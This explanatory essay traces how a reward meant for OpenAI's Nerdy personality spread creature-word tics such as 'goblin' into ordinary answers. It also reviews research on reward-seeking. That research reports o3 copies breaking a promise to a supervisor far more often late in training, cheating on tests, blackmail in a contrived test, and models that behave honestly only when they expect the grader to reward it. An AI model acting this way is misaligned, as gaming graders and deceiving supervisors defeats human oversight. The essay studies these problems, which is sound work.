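The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of answers, so it doesn't measure how many answers with goblins scored higher, or by how much. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, answers that mentioned them would still have scored higher in about half the datasets by chance.

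This did not explain the goblins in ordinary answers, so OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In the example above, a threefold rise would take Nerdy answers from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, and ordinary answers from 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800.

A proportional rise leaves the ratio between the two settings unchanged, so most of the 78-fold difference probably came from the prompt and the people who used it, not from the reward. The concentration of goblin mentions in one setting led OpenAI to the reward responsible, but that reward was increasing them everywhere.

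### A poor proxy and a leak

Two things went wrong, and the first was an ordinary proxy failure. OpenAI wanted playful answers, which are more likely than dry ones to mention goblins. The reward scored answers that mentioned creatures higher, so the model could get a higher reward by mentioning them, even when they didn't make the answer more playful.

The second was a failure of scope. OpenAI applied its reward only in the intended setting, but the model carried what it learned into other settings. This differs from the garden example, where the flower penalty itself stayed on in winter.

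Either fault could have occurred alone. If the reward had measured playfulness perfectly, ordinary answers might still have become more playful, but OpenAI would have had no single word to count to track the change. If the habit had stayed in its setting, the goblins would have appeared only in an optional personality.

The Nerdy reward did nothing to stop the style from spreading to ordinary answers, because it neither rewarded nor penalised goblins there. A developer could add some ordinary prompts to the same training and penalise the Nerdy style in the answers, which would encourage the model to use that style only in the Nerdy setting. OpenAI doesn't mention trying this.

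### Model outputs as training data

Developers often use a model's answers as examples for further training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, and an earlier model may have written many of them. OpenAI describes how this could amplify the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's answers.
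4. Developers use those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

Once an answer enters the fine-tuning data, the original limit on the reward no longer matters. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

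OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The new model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bars the model from talking about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who wanted the goblins back.

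The filter may not remove the habit either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The study examined three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Two of them, blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date, came largely from the model that had written the example answers. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed these traits, but deleting those prompts did not.

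One possible reason is that a filter misses mild versions of a trait. Goblins should be easier to filter than blackmail, since a program can search for the word. But the search finds only the creatures on its list, and a model that tends to use creature metaphors could switch from goblins to badgers. Engels and Nanda's results suggest that rewriting the affected answers with a model that lacks the habit might work better than deleting them. OpenAI's April account doesn't include results for a model trained after its fixes.

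### What the audit measured and what it inferred

The audit measured how often the words appeared, where they appeared and how the Nerdy reward scored answers containing them. Comparing answers to the same task was sensible, because some tasks naturally involve more goblins than others. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which may have affected their scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in each answer and scoring the answers again.

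OpenAI infers that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins in ordinary answers, saying only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise is good evidence for this, but a second reward that applied everywhere and also favoured creatures could have produced the same pattern. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

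The decline after March doesn't settle the matter. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which would happen if most of them came from people using its prompt. OpenAI also changed both the reward and the data for later models, so a decline in those models wouldn't show which change had worked.

The feedback loop is the least certain part of the account. OpenAI found examples mentioning the creatures in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but didn't measure how much they added to the habit. The habit grew further in GPT-5.5 even though it had no Nerdy option, which fits the explanation, but GPT-5.5 also differed from GPT-5.4 in other ways.

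### Why a rewarded habit can spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour grows under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's answers and those answers have an average advantage of Ā, then each batch of training changes the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. As with the short wrong answers in mathematics, the push depends on how common the behaviour already is and on its reward. With the same advantage, goblins that appear in 1 answer in 100 get a push 78 times as large as goblins that appear in 1 in 7,800. The Nerdy prompt made goblins common enough for the reward to reinforce them.

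Under the formula, if fine-tuning on goblin answers makes goblins ten times as common before reinforcement learning begins, the same reward initially increases their frequency ten times as fast. Across 318 training runs, the report finds that starting frequency and advantage together predict actual gains better than starting frequency alone.

A tendency shared by all settings could explain the spread. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are the sum of two numbers, one for the setting and one that all settings share. Training under the Nerdy prompt could raise either number. If it raises the shared one by 1.1, the odds roughly triple in every setting. For a rare word, odds and frequency are almost the same, so mentions rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt, as OpenAI observed. This is only a simple model, but it shows that a proportional rise doesn't require a special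 mechanism. Training only has to change a general tendency instead of the response to one prompt.

The essay *Physics of RL* proposes a mathematical toy model that treats such connections as measurable. In the model, making a way of reasoning more common in one training environment also makes it more common in others, usually by less. The transfer is larger when the environments are more similar. ChatGPT with a paragraph about being nerdy and ChatGPT without it are almost the same environment, so nearly complete transfer is not surprising.

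The essay is mainly about a different kind of trait, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn reward and does it, instead of just having habits that earn reward. This can earn reward in every environment, whereas a habit such as mentioning goblins does so only where a reward happens to favour it.

Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among several environments, and a tenth of the reinforcement from each environment carries over to every other. With 5 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 0.2 of the reinforcement there. A strategy that works in all of them gets the same 0.2 plus 0.02 from each of the other four, for a total of 0.28. With 50 environments, the trick gets 0.02 and the general strategy gets 0.118. The general strategy's advantage grows from 1.4 times to 5.9 times because each environment, and so each local trick,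 gets a smaller share of the training.

The essay's simulations suggest the same. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety makes it dominate by the end of training, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it. General usefulness also isn't a bad sign in itself, since, as one commenter pointed out, arithmetic probably generalises well too.

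In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a more formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on a range of training pipelines and models. Arguments about why traits spread are still mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements to provide a shared basis for comparing and testing them.

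A reward limited to one setting can therefore affect behaviour in other settings in two ways. The settings may be so similar that the habit carries over, as with the goblins. Or the model may learn a strategy that is useful in many settings, and each new reward then reinforces it.

### A habit or a strategy

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has a habit or is pursuing reward. When the grader (the automatic process that scores answers in training) rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

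They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

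The grader's and users' preferences must conflict, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers used documents instead of a statement in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise that it was being tested.

To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually did, except with a model trained to please users. On three of the four tests, that model leaned slightly towards the grader when the user and the grader conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak training rather than to the method.

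They then applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents put two of those three in conflict with each other, the results changed much less between stages.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed them. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

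| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was more honest than the other when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only in that situation would have thought training had improved it.

The study also found that rewarding a narrow behaviour can affect unrelated ones. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far this version shifted its choice between loops and the compact style towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, similar training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

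The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in particular settings, and limit their claims to the settings they tested. A model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Even in coding, the increase during o3's training was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

The effect may not occur in every model, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training differs from o3's, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

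The goblins look more like a habit. The Nerdy reward gave no credit for creatures in ordinary answers, so a model that was seeking reward and had learned this would have mentioned them only under the Nerdy prompt. The model could still have been mistaken about which reward applied, and OpenAI reports no test of its beliefs. The method used on o3 could test whether such beliefs mattered, by comparing copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about whether graders like goblins. If the copies kept mentioning goblins equally often, the goblins would be a habit.

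If the goblins are a habit, penalising them in ordinary answers should weaken it. But a reward-seeking model might learn only that graders dislike goblins in those answers, and bring them back wherever it expected a different grader or none.
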